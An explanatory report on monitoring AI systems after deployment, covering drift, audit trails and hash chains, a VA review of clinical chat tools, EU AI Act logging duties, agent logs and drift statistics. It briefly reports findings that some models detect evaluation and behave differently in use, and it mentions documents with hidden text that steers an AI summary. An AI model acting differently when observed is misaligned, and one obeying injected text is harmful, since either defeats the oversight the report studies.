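# Monitoring, Audit Trails and Escalation After AI Systems Are Deployed

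## What has to happen after an AI system is released

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system, and the parts it works with, once people use it for real work. It starts when pre-release testing ends. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, shares this job with the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Measurement doesn't fix problems by itself, so monitoring also needs records of what the system did, rules on whom to tell when something looks wrong, authority to switch the system off, reports to outsiders, and audits.

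In a hypothetical case, a public benefits office that receives 4,000 claims a week buys software that gives each claim a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100. Any claim above 80 goes to an investigator, and payment stops until the investigator clears it. The software also contains a language model, licensed from a second company, which writes the investigator a half-page summary of the claimant's file.

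### Why testing before release is not enough

Before signing the contract, the office runs the software on 1,000 old claims with known outcomes, and the results are good. The test is worth doing, but it can easily miss rare failures. If an unusual type of file makes the software fail once in 10,000 claims, a test on 1,000 claims has about a 90% chance of containing no such file (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). In real use, the office processes 10,000 claims in two and a half weeks.

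The old claims also came from last year's claimants. If a large employer closes, or the office redesigns its form, the inputs no longer resemble the test data. This is one form of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. People also adapt to the system. Investigators may stop opening the full file because the summary is quicker to read, and claimants may learn which answers delay a payment. Meanwhile, the second company replaces its language model with a newer one, so the office is now running a system it never tested.

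Language models are also difficult to test because they usually choose each next word partly at random. The same file can produce one summary that mentions a claimant's second job and another that leaves it out. A good summary in the office's test therefore shows that the model can produce good summaries, but not how reliably it will do so.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives much the same reasons and adds that researchers have found some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Those models may behave differently in tests than in use. If so, a larger test before release would not help much.

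### What NIST counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues use "post-deployment" to mean the period from when a system goes into at least partial working operation, so a pilot in one district counts. They use "monitoring" for any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. It covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not broader economic trends or the spread of AI models through society. The definition therefore includes measuring the number of wrongly stopped payments, but not a national survey of how many benefits offices use AI.

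The team, based at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started from 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly by having three language models sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. In total, about 200 outside experts took part. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the participants' quotations come from notes. Most of the report concerns obstacles, from missing standards to cost. This method can show what practitioners worry about, but not how often deployed systems go wrong.

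The six resulting categories look like this in the benefits office:

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The monthly share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes per week in which claims get no score |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and can people understand it? | How often investigators open the full file as well as the summary |
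| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Uploaded documents with hidden text meant to steer the summary |
| Compliance | Does the system meet laws, standards and internal rules? | Whether each claimant with a stopped payment got the notice the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people in some districts give up claiming |

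The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. An investigator who trusts a bad summary is a human-factors problem and soon a functionality problem too. The last category also fits the definition awkwardly, since people who never file a claim are not really a component of the system. Still, the list is useful for finding what nobody is monitoring. The IT department will probably track outages without being asked, and the lawyers will track the notices, but nobody is obviously responsible for checking whether investigators still open the files. Human factors also came up proportionally more often among workshop participants than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have underexplored the subject.

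### From a record to an audit

A measurement helps a claimant only if the office acts on it. The office has to record, detect, escalate, correct, report and audit, and a failure at any of these steps can undo good work at the others.

In March the office puts a new claim form online. It asks about each job separately instead of asking for total monthly income, but the software reads only the first answer. Claimants with several part-time jobs therefore seem to be hiding earnings that appear in the tax records, so their scores go up. Flagged claims rise from 200 a week to 360, and nearly all of the extra 160 come from honest people.

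Working this out later depends on the log, an automatic, time-stamped record of events in the system. A useful entry would hold the claimant's answers, the versions of the form and the models, the score, the summary and the investigator's decision. If the office also records who approved the new form and when, it has an audit trail, from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators need both the technical events and the organisational context of design changes, safeguards and approval routes. If the log omits the form version, the office can see that flags went up, but it cannot identify the claims that the form spoiled and so does not know whom to pay.

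Records are useful only if someone or something checks them. The office has set a limit of 250 flags a week, and in the first full week after the change the count exceeds it and triggers an alert, a signal that a monitored value has met a preset condition. Without the limit, the office would first learn of the problem from phone calls by people who cannot pay their rent. A six-week delay would mean 960 wrongly flagged claims, and during those weeks managers would see no alerts, just as they would if there were no problem.

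Those telephone calls matter even where automatic detection exists. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That share may be different in a benefits office, and it excludes incidents that went unnoticed. But it is large enough that the detection system should include a complaints line, with someone responsible for comparing the complaints with the log.

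The alert reaches a data analyst, who has no power to stop the system. An escalation protocol sets out who must be told of a problem, how quickly, and who may restrict or stop the system. Under this office's protocol, the analyst has one working day to tell the head of claims, who may suspend the automatic holds. Without a protocol, the analyst might write to the vendor's help desk and wait, while the head of claims keeps assuming that fraud is rising. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list this question as still open.

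Rollback, the familiar remedy of returning a system to an earlier version, would not fix this problem, because an earlier version of the scoring model would misread the new form in the same way. The office has to restore the old form or have the software read all the answers. It also has to score the affected claims again and release the payments. If it repairs only the software, the weekly count drops back to 200 and the problem seems solved, but the claimants affected in earlier weeks are still waiting for their money.

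The office then tells the claimants, the vendor and, where the law requires it, a public authority. Otherwise, every other office with the same software and a similar form has to discover the fault for itself, and the vendor never sees the pattern. Definitions of a reportable event vary. The stopped payments are an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. If a clerk had caught the error before the form went live, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues find that most policy-oriented definitions, including the one in the EU AI Act, cover only harm that has happened, while some public incident databases also include near misses.

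Months later, an auditor who neither built nor runs the system samples claims and checks whether all this happened and whether it was enough. The limit of 250 flags caught the March error because the total rose. A fault that flagged 60 more part-time workers a week and 60 fewer pensioners would leave the total at 200 and set off no alert. Without audits, faults in the monitoring itself are the ones an office is least likely to find, because its other checks all rely on the same limits.

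### Who can see what

The March error was hard to see partly because no one organisation had all the facts. One provider, the company that trained the language model, knows how it tested the model and when it changed versions. It may see the text that passes through its servers, but may not know that the text affects somebody's rent. The other provider, the firm that built the fraud software, knows how the score works and which fields the software reads. The office, as deployer, knows the investigator's decision, the appeal and the outcome label (the correct answer for the case), which may arrive long after the score. The claimant knows that she declared both jobs and that her payment stopped, but she may not know that software was involved.

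Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every indicator of harm, and that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, are discovered only when the people affected report them. According to an index of developers' transparency cited by Rao and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models often learn how customers use their models only if a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Some barriers to sharing this information are legitimate. Activity logs can contain personal data that a deployer may not lawfully share without consent, and providers promise privacy to their business customers.

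Laws and standards mostly place the main responsibility for monitoring on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system. Those organisations then have to agree on who does what, often in a contract. In the invented case, the contract would need both to give the office a right to hear about model changes before they take effect and to ensure that the software firm hears about changes to the form.

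### Where the practice comes from

Medicine has had the same split for decades, since manufacturers know how they built a pacemaker but hospitals are where it fails. In 1984 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended reporting duties to hospitals. European lawmakers used the product-safety term "post-market monitoring" for a duty in the AI Act.

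Banks began monitoring models with credit scoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), that guidance made ongoing monitoring a core element of model validation, along with conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened.

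The banking agencies rescinded both texts on April 17, 2026, and issued a shorter replacement, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the core of the practice. Banks should check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change, and should consider adjusting or rebuilding it when results fall outside set thresholds. This applies to purchased models too, even when the vendor withholds code or data. The guidance also retains "effective challenge", which is criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed.

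The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also excluded generative AI and AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) because they consider both new and quickly changing. If the benefits office were a large bank, the guidance would probably cover its fraud score but not its summary writer.

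The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners dated November 4, 2026, addresses the systems that the April guidance left out. (Following an executive order, the agency now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The framework ties the strength of controls more to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes monitoring that covers rare, harmful events as well as average performance, and arrangements for detection, suspension, escalation and recovery that a bank may document and test. Examiners can ask a bank how it monitors a chatbot, but neither the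 April guidance nor the November framework requires the bank to monitor it.

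## Logs and audit trails

A bank that monitors its chatbot will eventually have to account for a particular answer the chatbot gave a customer. Engineers will first check the log, where a line might read "14:02:11, request received, model 12, reply sent after 1.8 seconds". Engineers keep logs mainly to find faults, so this one may include a lot about response times but nothing about why the bank deployed model 12. The bank needs an audit trail to explain that decision. An audit trail also records who approved what.

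*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design for an audit trail and compares it with the records that AI teams already keep. Model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with a model, cover its state at one release. Experiment trackers, software for recording training runs, store dataset versions, settings and test scores. They often don't show who approved a change or on what conditions, and the approval may well be in an email thread. The proposed trail is also meant to be tamper-evident, so that an auditor can detect later changes to it.

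### What an investigator needs

Most of the fields below come from Ojewale and colleagues. The examples are invented.

| Field | Example from a mortgage chatbot | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model 12, fine-tuned from a supplier's base model | The bank tests today's model instead of the one the customer used |
| Prompt version and settings | Template 45, and the setting for how much the wording may vary | A badly worded instruction looks like a fault in the model |
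| Input | "I earn $4,100 a month and want to borrow $310,000" | Nobody can tell whether the customer left something out |
| Retrieved data | The rate sheet and eligibility rule that the system looked up | An outdated rate sheet looks like an invented rate |
| Output | The reply as the customer saw it, after any filters | The bank has only the customer's memory of it |
| Tool calls | The figures sent to the affordability calculator and the result | A wrong input and a faulty calculator look the same |
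| Human edits | A loan officer changed "suitable" to "may be suitable" | The bank blames the model for a person's sentence, or the reverse |
| Approvals | Who allowed the launch, for which customers, on what evidence | Nobody can tell whether the chatbot was working within its permitted scope |
| Waivers | The risk committee postponed a test on self-employed applicants until June 30 | A risk that the committee accepted looks like an oversight |
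| Times | When each of these things happened | Nobody can tell whether a change came before or after the answer |

The record should include the output even when the bank has all the other technical fields, because the same version may give a different reply if asked the same question again. Rerunning the question a hundred times could show the bank how often model 12 recommends an unsuitable loan, but not whether it recommended one that afternoon.

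### The mortgage chatbot

Ojewale and colleagues develop their design around an invented case in which a retail bank launches BankGPT, an assistant that explains mortgages, estimates what a customer can afford and refers people to staff. Loan officers keep the formal authority to lend. The bank licenses a base model, and a model risk committee approves both the model and the customer-service transcripts used to fine-tune it (train it further). Engineers then write the prompt templates, connect the assistant to the product catalogue, add filters for inappropriate content and release it to some web and mobile users.

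Months later, a customer complains. She followed the assistant's guidance, but the bank's underwriters told her that the mortgage it recommended did not suit her income and risk profile. The compliance team now has to find out which model, template and settings the assistant used, whether the approval covered her, and whether anyone made an emergency fix the week she used it. In many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

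With an audit trail, the team could filter for every event that concerns this assistant around the date of the conversation. It would find the fine-tuning run and its test results, the release, each change of template and each widening of the rollout, with who authorised it and the reason given. The team would still have to interview people and read the conversation, because a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. If template 45 went live on Monday and the bad advice followed on Tuesday, the template may have caused it, but so may a rate sheet that changed the same morning.

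### Capture, store and use

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters sit inside the bank's existing tools and send a structured message for each event. Training software reports the start and end of fine-tuning, with the code version, dataset version and a checksum of the resulting model. Deployment software reports releases, rollbacks and template changes. The live service reports requests, replies, triggered filters, detected drift and the opening and closing of incidents. Every message carries the same identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an auditor can connect a reply in October with a training run in March.

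People have to make the remaining entries themselves. Ojewale and colleagues define three kinds: an approval, a risk waiver (permission to depart from a standard control for a limited time or scope) and an attestation (a signed statement, such as one that the bank has a licence for its training data). Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the model or deployment concerned, any limits such as permitted user groups, and the supporting documents. These entries are the easiest to skip, because a committee can approve a model in a meeting and never log the decision.

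The design partly addresses this with sector-specific rules. A rule for high-risk uses might require an approval entry before any entry for a completed deployment. Software can then detect a missing approval.

The storage layer accepts new entries but allows no edits. A bank could use a database with write-once settings, or plain files whose integrity an outside time-stamping service helps to guarantee. Several companies could share a ledger that a neutral party runs. A supplier that will not open its logs can publish a signed pointer to one of its entries, along with a few harmless details such as the version number and a checksum of the model file. The bank's auditor can then check that the model on the bank's servers is the one the supplier tested, without reading the supplier's records. If suppliers are willing to sign, this would ease the problem that no single organisation holds all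 the facts.

The auditor works with the use layer, where she can check that the stored entries are intact, rebuild the timeline of one deployment, compare two approved releases and export selected entries for a regulator. The export can also be logged, so the bank knows who looked at what.

To demonstrate the design, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library that plugs into common software for training models and running web services. A developer can add the capture layer with a few lines of code. The researchers call the effort modest but give no measurements of slowdown or storage, and their study did not include a trial at a bank or hospital. They leave to future research whether auditors would use such trails and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

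### How a hash chain works

An append-only file is only as good as the promise not to edit it. The design therefore adds a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, always the same code for the same text. SHA-256, the function in the prototype, produces 256 bits, and its designers intended that nobody could practically find two texts with the same code. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

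h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

A toy function makes the mechanism visible. Let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry and keep the last two digits, with a starting value of 1. (A forger could beat this function in seconds, which is why real systems use SHA-256.)

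| Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Committee approves model 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
| 2. Prompt template 45 goes live | 7 × 19 + 45 = 178 | 78 |
| 3. Chatbot opens to 30% of customers | 7 × 78 + 30 = 576 | 76 |

Suppose template 45 caused the bad advice, and an employee changes entry 2 to make it look as though the older template 44 was live. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 19 + 44 = 177, so 77, where the file has 78. If the employee also changes the 78 to 77, the auditor's result for entry 3 is 7 × 77 + 30 = 569, so 69, where the file has 76. The auditor would also detect the deletion of entry 2, because the result for entry 3 would be 7 × 19 + 30 = 163, so 63 instead of 76.

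But the employee can also replace the 76 with 69, and then every calculation agrees. This is easy even with SHA-256, because the function is public and an ordinary computer can recalculate a million short entries in seconds. The forgery can be detected only if someone outside the employee's reach recorded that the latest hash was 76. The same is true if the employee deletes entries from the end, because without entry 3, the hashes 19 and 78 are still correct. A chain on its own therefore can't support Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying it can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

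The paper lists two remedies for tampering by insiders. The bank can send the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service, or each writer can sign entries with a secret key. The prototype uses neither and relies on the hash chain alone. If the bank deposits a hash with its auditor every midnight, an insider can still rewrite entries made since the last deposit undetected, but not earlier ones. Signatures prevent forgery by anyone without the key, but do little to stop the person who holds it.

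Hashing cannot reveal an event that never reached the log or an entry that was false when someone wrote it. If an engineer changes the template by hand on the server, where no emitter is running, the chain stays valid but has no entry for the change. Finding these problems requires a second record from another source. If the supplier billed the bank for 41,200 conversations last month and the trail has 40,950, 250 are missing and someone should find out why.

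### AI-written notes at Veterans Affairs

Ojewale and colleagues also imagine a hospital whose staff notice delayed follow-ups on abnormal test results, many of them in visits where the doctor drafted the note with an AI assistant. The safety team wants to know which notes the assistant wrote. Investigators at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for former soldiers, could not have answered that question.

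The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, an independent watchdog, began reviewing the clinical use of AI chat tools in October 2025. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an early warning published in January, reported that the Veterans Health Administration, the department's medical arm, had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The full findings followed on June 11 in VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

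The inspectors read policies, internal documents, messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health administration and the department's technology office. A government shutdown interrupted them for just over three weeks, and they finished their analysis on February 5, 2026. They used Copilot Chat, one of the tools under review, to help sift their material, and checked its output against the originals. The inspectors reviewed how the department governs the tools. They did not measure the tools' accuracy or compare AI-written notes with what happened to patients.

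Staff may enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and the department's own VA GPT, and can copy the output into a patient's health record. Neither tool was built for clinical work, and the department does not check the prompts that staff write for them. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an app that two employees had made for sharing them, and classed 79 (59%) as clinical. The clinical prompts included 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. Enthusiasts chose to share these prompts, so the percentage is weak evidence of how the whole workforce uses the tools, but the prompts do show that staff were openly using them for clinical work.

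VA OIG found no way to measure clinical use of VA GPT, so it relied on traffic to two internal discussion sites. Over 90 days, the larger site had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies. These figures may include people who never used VA GPT on a patient and miss doctors who use it every day.

The department also had no way to tag a note that AI had helped to write, so the text looks like any other once it is in the health record. The inspectors searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that AI had harmed no one, because the reporting form had no AI category. The lead for AI at the department's patient safety centre said that a manager may categorise a report by what happened to the patient and never mention the tool. The centre had asked for an AI category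 in 2025 but had received no formal decision.

VA OIG cites work by Elham Asgari and colleagues on AI-written clinical documentation as evidence that errors are likely. They found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations (statements the system made up) and a 3.5% rate of omissions. They judged 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The rates in VA's tools may be higher or lower, but the department cannot find out without tags.

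The department does this better for Ambient AI Scribe, a product it is piloting that listens to a visit and drafts the note. VA classed the scribe as "high-impact" under a 2025 White House memorandum, which requires testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training, human oversight, an appeals process and user feedback. It did not class the chat tools that way, although most of the clinical prompts that inspectors found were for similar work. A doctor could therefore produce much the same note with either tool, but only the scribe would be monitored.

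VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and put the responsibility on the user. The same memorandum gave them some support, since it directs agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, and one leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG rejects the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages while these tools compose new text, and it points out that the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk. The inspectors seem right about the comparison. The leaders have a fair point that nobody can test a general-purpose tool for every use in advance, but this makes a record of actual use more important.

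The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health:

- review how staff use the chat tools now, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks
- evaluate whether safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should also apply to the chat tools
- build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events

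The Under Secretary agreed in principle with the first and fully with the other two, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. A working group will write guidance on testing, continuing monitoring, training, "transparency mechanisms" and penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety centre is leading work to add AI to the reporting system. Some coordination had already begun after the January warning. The department did not specifically commit to labelling AI-written notes, though a label might count as a transparency mechanism. A safety manager who cannot tell that AI wrote a note has no reason to choose the AI category, even on a good reporting form.

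### What EU law and the draft standards require

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events relevant for spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and letting the deployer monitor the system in operation. High-risk systems are roughly those in listed sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and those in regulated products. The duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

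Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* tells providers to work out the fields from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. This is sensible for a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices, but logs will tend to contain the least information about risks the provider failed to foresee. In the benefits office, a provider who did not anticipate a new claim form would have had no reason to log the form's version.

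Article 12 also does not require tamper-evident logs or a record of who approved what. A company can therefore comply by keeping a log without an audit trail, although other parts of the Act require documentation and quality management.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers for the logs they control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other financial records.

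Some harms take longer than six months to appear. If the mortgage customer talked to the assistant in January and the underwriters turned her down in September, a bank that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted the conversation in July. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" probably oblige a lender to keep logs for longer, but nobody has yet had to test this. The duty also covers only logs under the bank's control, so if a hosted chatbot's logs stay on the supplier's servers, the bank may have little to keep unless its contract gives it a copy.

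The amendments that entered into force in July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the wording of any of the three articles. However, a new provision allows the European Commission to limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in certain regulated products if the safety laws for those products protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which.

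*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems concerned or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It gives no figures. A company can easily check this by picking a decision from five months ago and asking for its log by the end of the day.

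*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a more basic objection. It argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. Someone investigating why benefit payments were stopped might find a perfect log of the score, the summary and a click on "confirm", but could not tell from it whether the caseworker had opened the file. Logging how long the file was open would help a little, but it would mean watching the caseworker more closely.

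Companies that want more detail than the Act provides are waiting for standards. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC put a draft standard on AI system logging, number 24970, to a vote that ran from November 2025 to February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft groups the triggers for a log entry under operation (software errors, unusual inputs, user requests), automated monitoring (attacks, bias, drift) and human oversight. It separates required from recommended information and covers access by users, providers and third parties. It also has a clause on monitoring the logging component itself, which is relevant to the problem of events that never reach the log. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system down.

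ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), and was still a final draft in September. A companion European standard, EN 18229-1, was out for comment in June. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British edition of that consultation draft, dated May 28. The European standard matters more for compliance because, as Smith explains, it will carry the mapping to the Act that creates a presumption of conformity. This means that regulators start by assuming that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirement.

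### Privacy and the urge to keep everything

There is a strong case against storing every question, document and reply for ever, even though that would be the simplest way to satisfy future investigators. Mortgage logs contain incomes, debts and sometimes details of a divorce, and clinical logs contain diagnoses. Each additional copy could be stolen, or read by a curious colleague. Logs also contain information about staff. A field for human edits is useful after a complaint, but it also measures how fast each loan officer works and how often she overrules the system. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, and ask that logs favour metadata (data about an event, such as its time and the model version) over raw text.

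One way to protect logged text is to limit who can read it. The main trail can hold metadata, hashes and redacted summaries, with a pointer to the full text in a separate store that few people can open. The system also logs each time someone views the full text. This works fairly well against curious colleagues, but less well against a thief who gets into the store. It also makes investigations harder, because an investigator who has only the metadata can see that the assistant replied at 14:02 but not that it recommended the wrong loan.

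Deleting logged text after a short time also keeps it from thieves, but investigators lose access to it too. That loss matters most when a harm takes a long time to notice. In the hypothetical hospital, the safety office noticed the delayed follow-ups only several months after the rollout.

Pseudonyms are a compromise in which a code replaces the customer's name and someone else holds the key that links the two. An analyst can follow customer 8841 through six conversations without knowing who she is. But free text often identifies people even when their names have been replaced. Many local people could recognise the writer of "I'm the only vet in the village and my husband has just left."

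European lawmakers combined all these measures to settle a similar conflict. A new Article 4a in the AI Act allows providers to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias if other data is not sufficient. Providers must use pseudonyms or similar protection, restrict and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article does not govern logs in general, but a company could apply the same conditions to its logs.

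A missing entry breaks the calculation in a hash chain, so the bank can put only a hash of each conversation in the chain and keep the conversation itself in the separate store. It can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. It should mix a long random number into each text before hashing and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise someone could work out short texts, such as a yes or a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matched.

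A bank does not need to keep every log field for the same length of time. Versions, templates, approvals and waivers contain hardly any customer data, so the bank can keep them for as long as anyone might complain. It can delete conversations much sooner, except those under dispute. If a customer complains after the bank has deleted her conversation, it can still establish which model and template she dealt with and who approved them, but it cannot confirm what the assistant told her. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision at stake. It may be fine for questions about opening hours, but it is hard to defend for a recommendation to borrow $310,000.

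### What agents add

A chatbot exchange consists mostly of one question and one answer, but an AI agent takes several steps and acts in other people's systems. Suppose a bank customer emails, "Please move my payment date to the 28th." An agent reads the email, looks up her account, uses a calculator to work out the extra interest, changes the date in the loan system and sends her a letter. But she has two loans, and the agent has changed the date on the wrong one.

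The evidence now lies in the logs of five systems, each with its own format and clock. If the mail server's clock runs 40 seconds fast, the request may seem to arrive after the change it caused. Ojewale and colleagues describe matching events across such systems as an open challenge. Their basic record has fields for the system and the actor, but not for the task or the previous step. A bank that runs agents would have to add both fields and pass the same task number to every system the agent uses.

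Longer tasks are also more likely to have gaps in their logs. If each step has a 99% chance of being logged properly, independently of the others, a 20-step task has only about an 82% chance of a complete record (0.99^20 ≈ 0.818). The missing entry may be for the step in which the agent picked the loan.

Shared credentials make the remaining entries harder to attribute. The loan system may record that "service account 7" changed the date, but if thirty agents and a nightly batch job all log in as service account 7, the entry doesn't show which of them made the change. It is worse if the agent borrows a loan officer's login, because the log then attributes the agent's change to the officer. Each agent needs its own identity, and each entry needs a second field for the person the agent was acting for.

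The software that carries out an agent's tool calls should write the log entries, and the agent should not have permission to edit them, because an agent's own summary of its work can be wrong like any other model output. A bank would still have far too many entries to read by hand, which is one reason companies use automated review.

Hash chains can help with the unreliable clocks. Each system keeps its own chain, and when the agent asks the loan system for a change, it sends the latest hash from its chain. The loan system includes that hash in its entry. Since nobody could have known the hash before the agent's entry existed, the change must have come after that entry, whatever the clocks show. Ojewale and colleagues leave the coordination of many writers at scale to future work.

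## Detecting declining accuracy and unequal errors in predictive systems

The benefits office has to compare its fraud scores with outcome labels to find out which scores were right, so even a complete log of the scores is not enough. A label may take months to arrive or may never come. Most methods for monitoring predictive systems are ways of coping with late or missing labels.

### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

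When a large employer closes, the office gets more claims from people with irregular earnings. The office can detect this drift in the inputs within the week because it needs only the claims to do so. It can also see whether the spread of scores has changed.

Suppose that from July a new law lets claimants keep $500 a month from casual work without declaring it. Undeclared earnings of $400 a month suggested fraud in June but are now legal. The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, while the claims and scores look the same as before. The office can detect this only from outcome labels, for instance when investigators start clearing most of the people they check.

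A visible change in inputs may also be harmless, since the software may handle irregular earnings well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late, warns that harmless shifts should not trigger costly interventions.

### The population stability index

A common measure of changed inputs, long used in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides past cases into bins and compares each bin's expected share with its share now:

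PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the expected share of cases in bin i, a_i is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose last year's claimants fell into four age groups of equal size, and the office has since moved its form online.

| Age group | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln(0.35 / 0.25) = 0.034 |
| 30 to 44 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
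| 45 to 59 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 60 and over | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × ln(0.15 / 0.25) = 0.051 |

The total is about 0.085. Analysts usually treat anything under 0.1 as stable, so there is no alert, even though the oldest group's share has fallen by 40%. At 4,000 claims a week, that is 400 fewer weekly claims from people over 60, perhaps because they can't use the new form. The office would notice the drop if it also set a limit for each bin.

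The usual limit also does not account for sample size. With ten bins and only 100 new cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. With four bins and 4,000 new cases, chance produces less than 0.001, so a value of 0.085 almost certainly reflects a real change. Analysts usually calculate the index for one input at a time, so they can miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, the shares of young claimants and of part-time workers may both stay the same while the number of young part-time workers doubles.

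### Adding up small errors

If the office can get some labels quickly, it can monitor accuracy directly. Suppose staff recheck 100 randomly chosen claims each week and normally find 10 wrong scores. A limit of 20 would catch a sudden failure, but not a slow rise to 14. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alert when S_t > h

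Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, k is the number the office tolerates, and h is the alert limit. The sum starts at 0 and never goes below it, so a period with few errors can't offset a later one with many. With k = 12 and h = 8, weekly counts of 13, 14, 11, 15, 14 and 14 give sums of 1, 3, 2, 5, 7 and 9. The sum passes the limit in week six, although no single week's count looked alarming.

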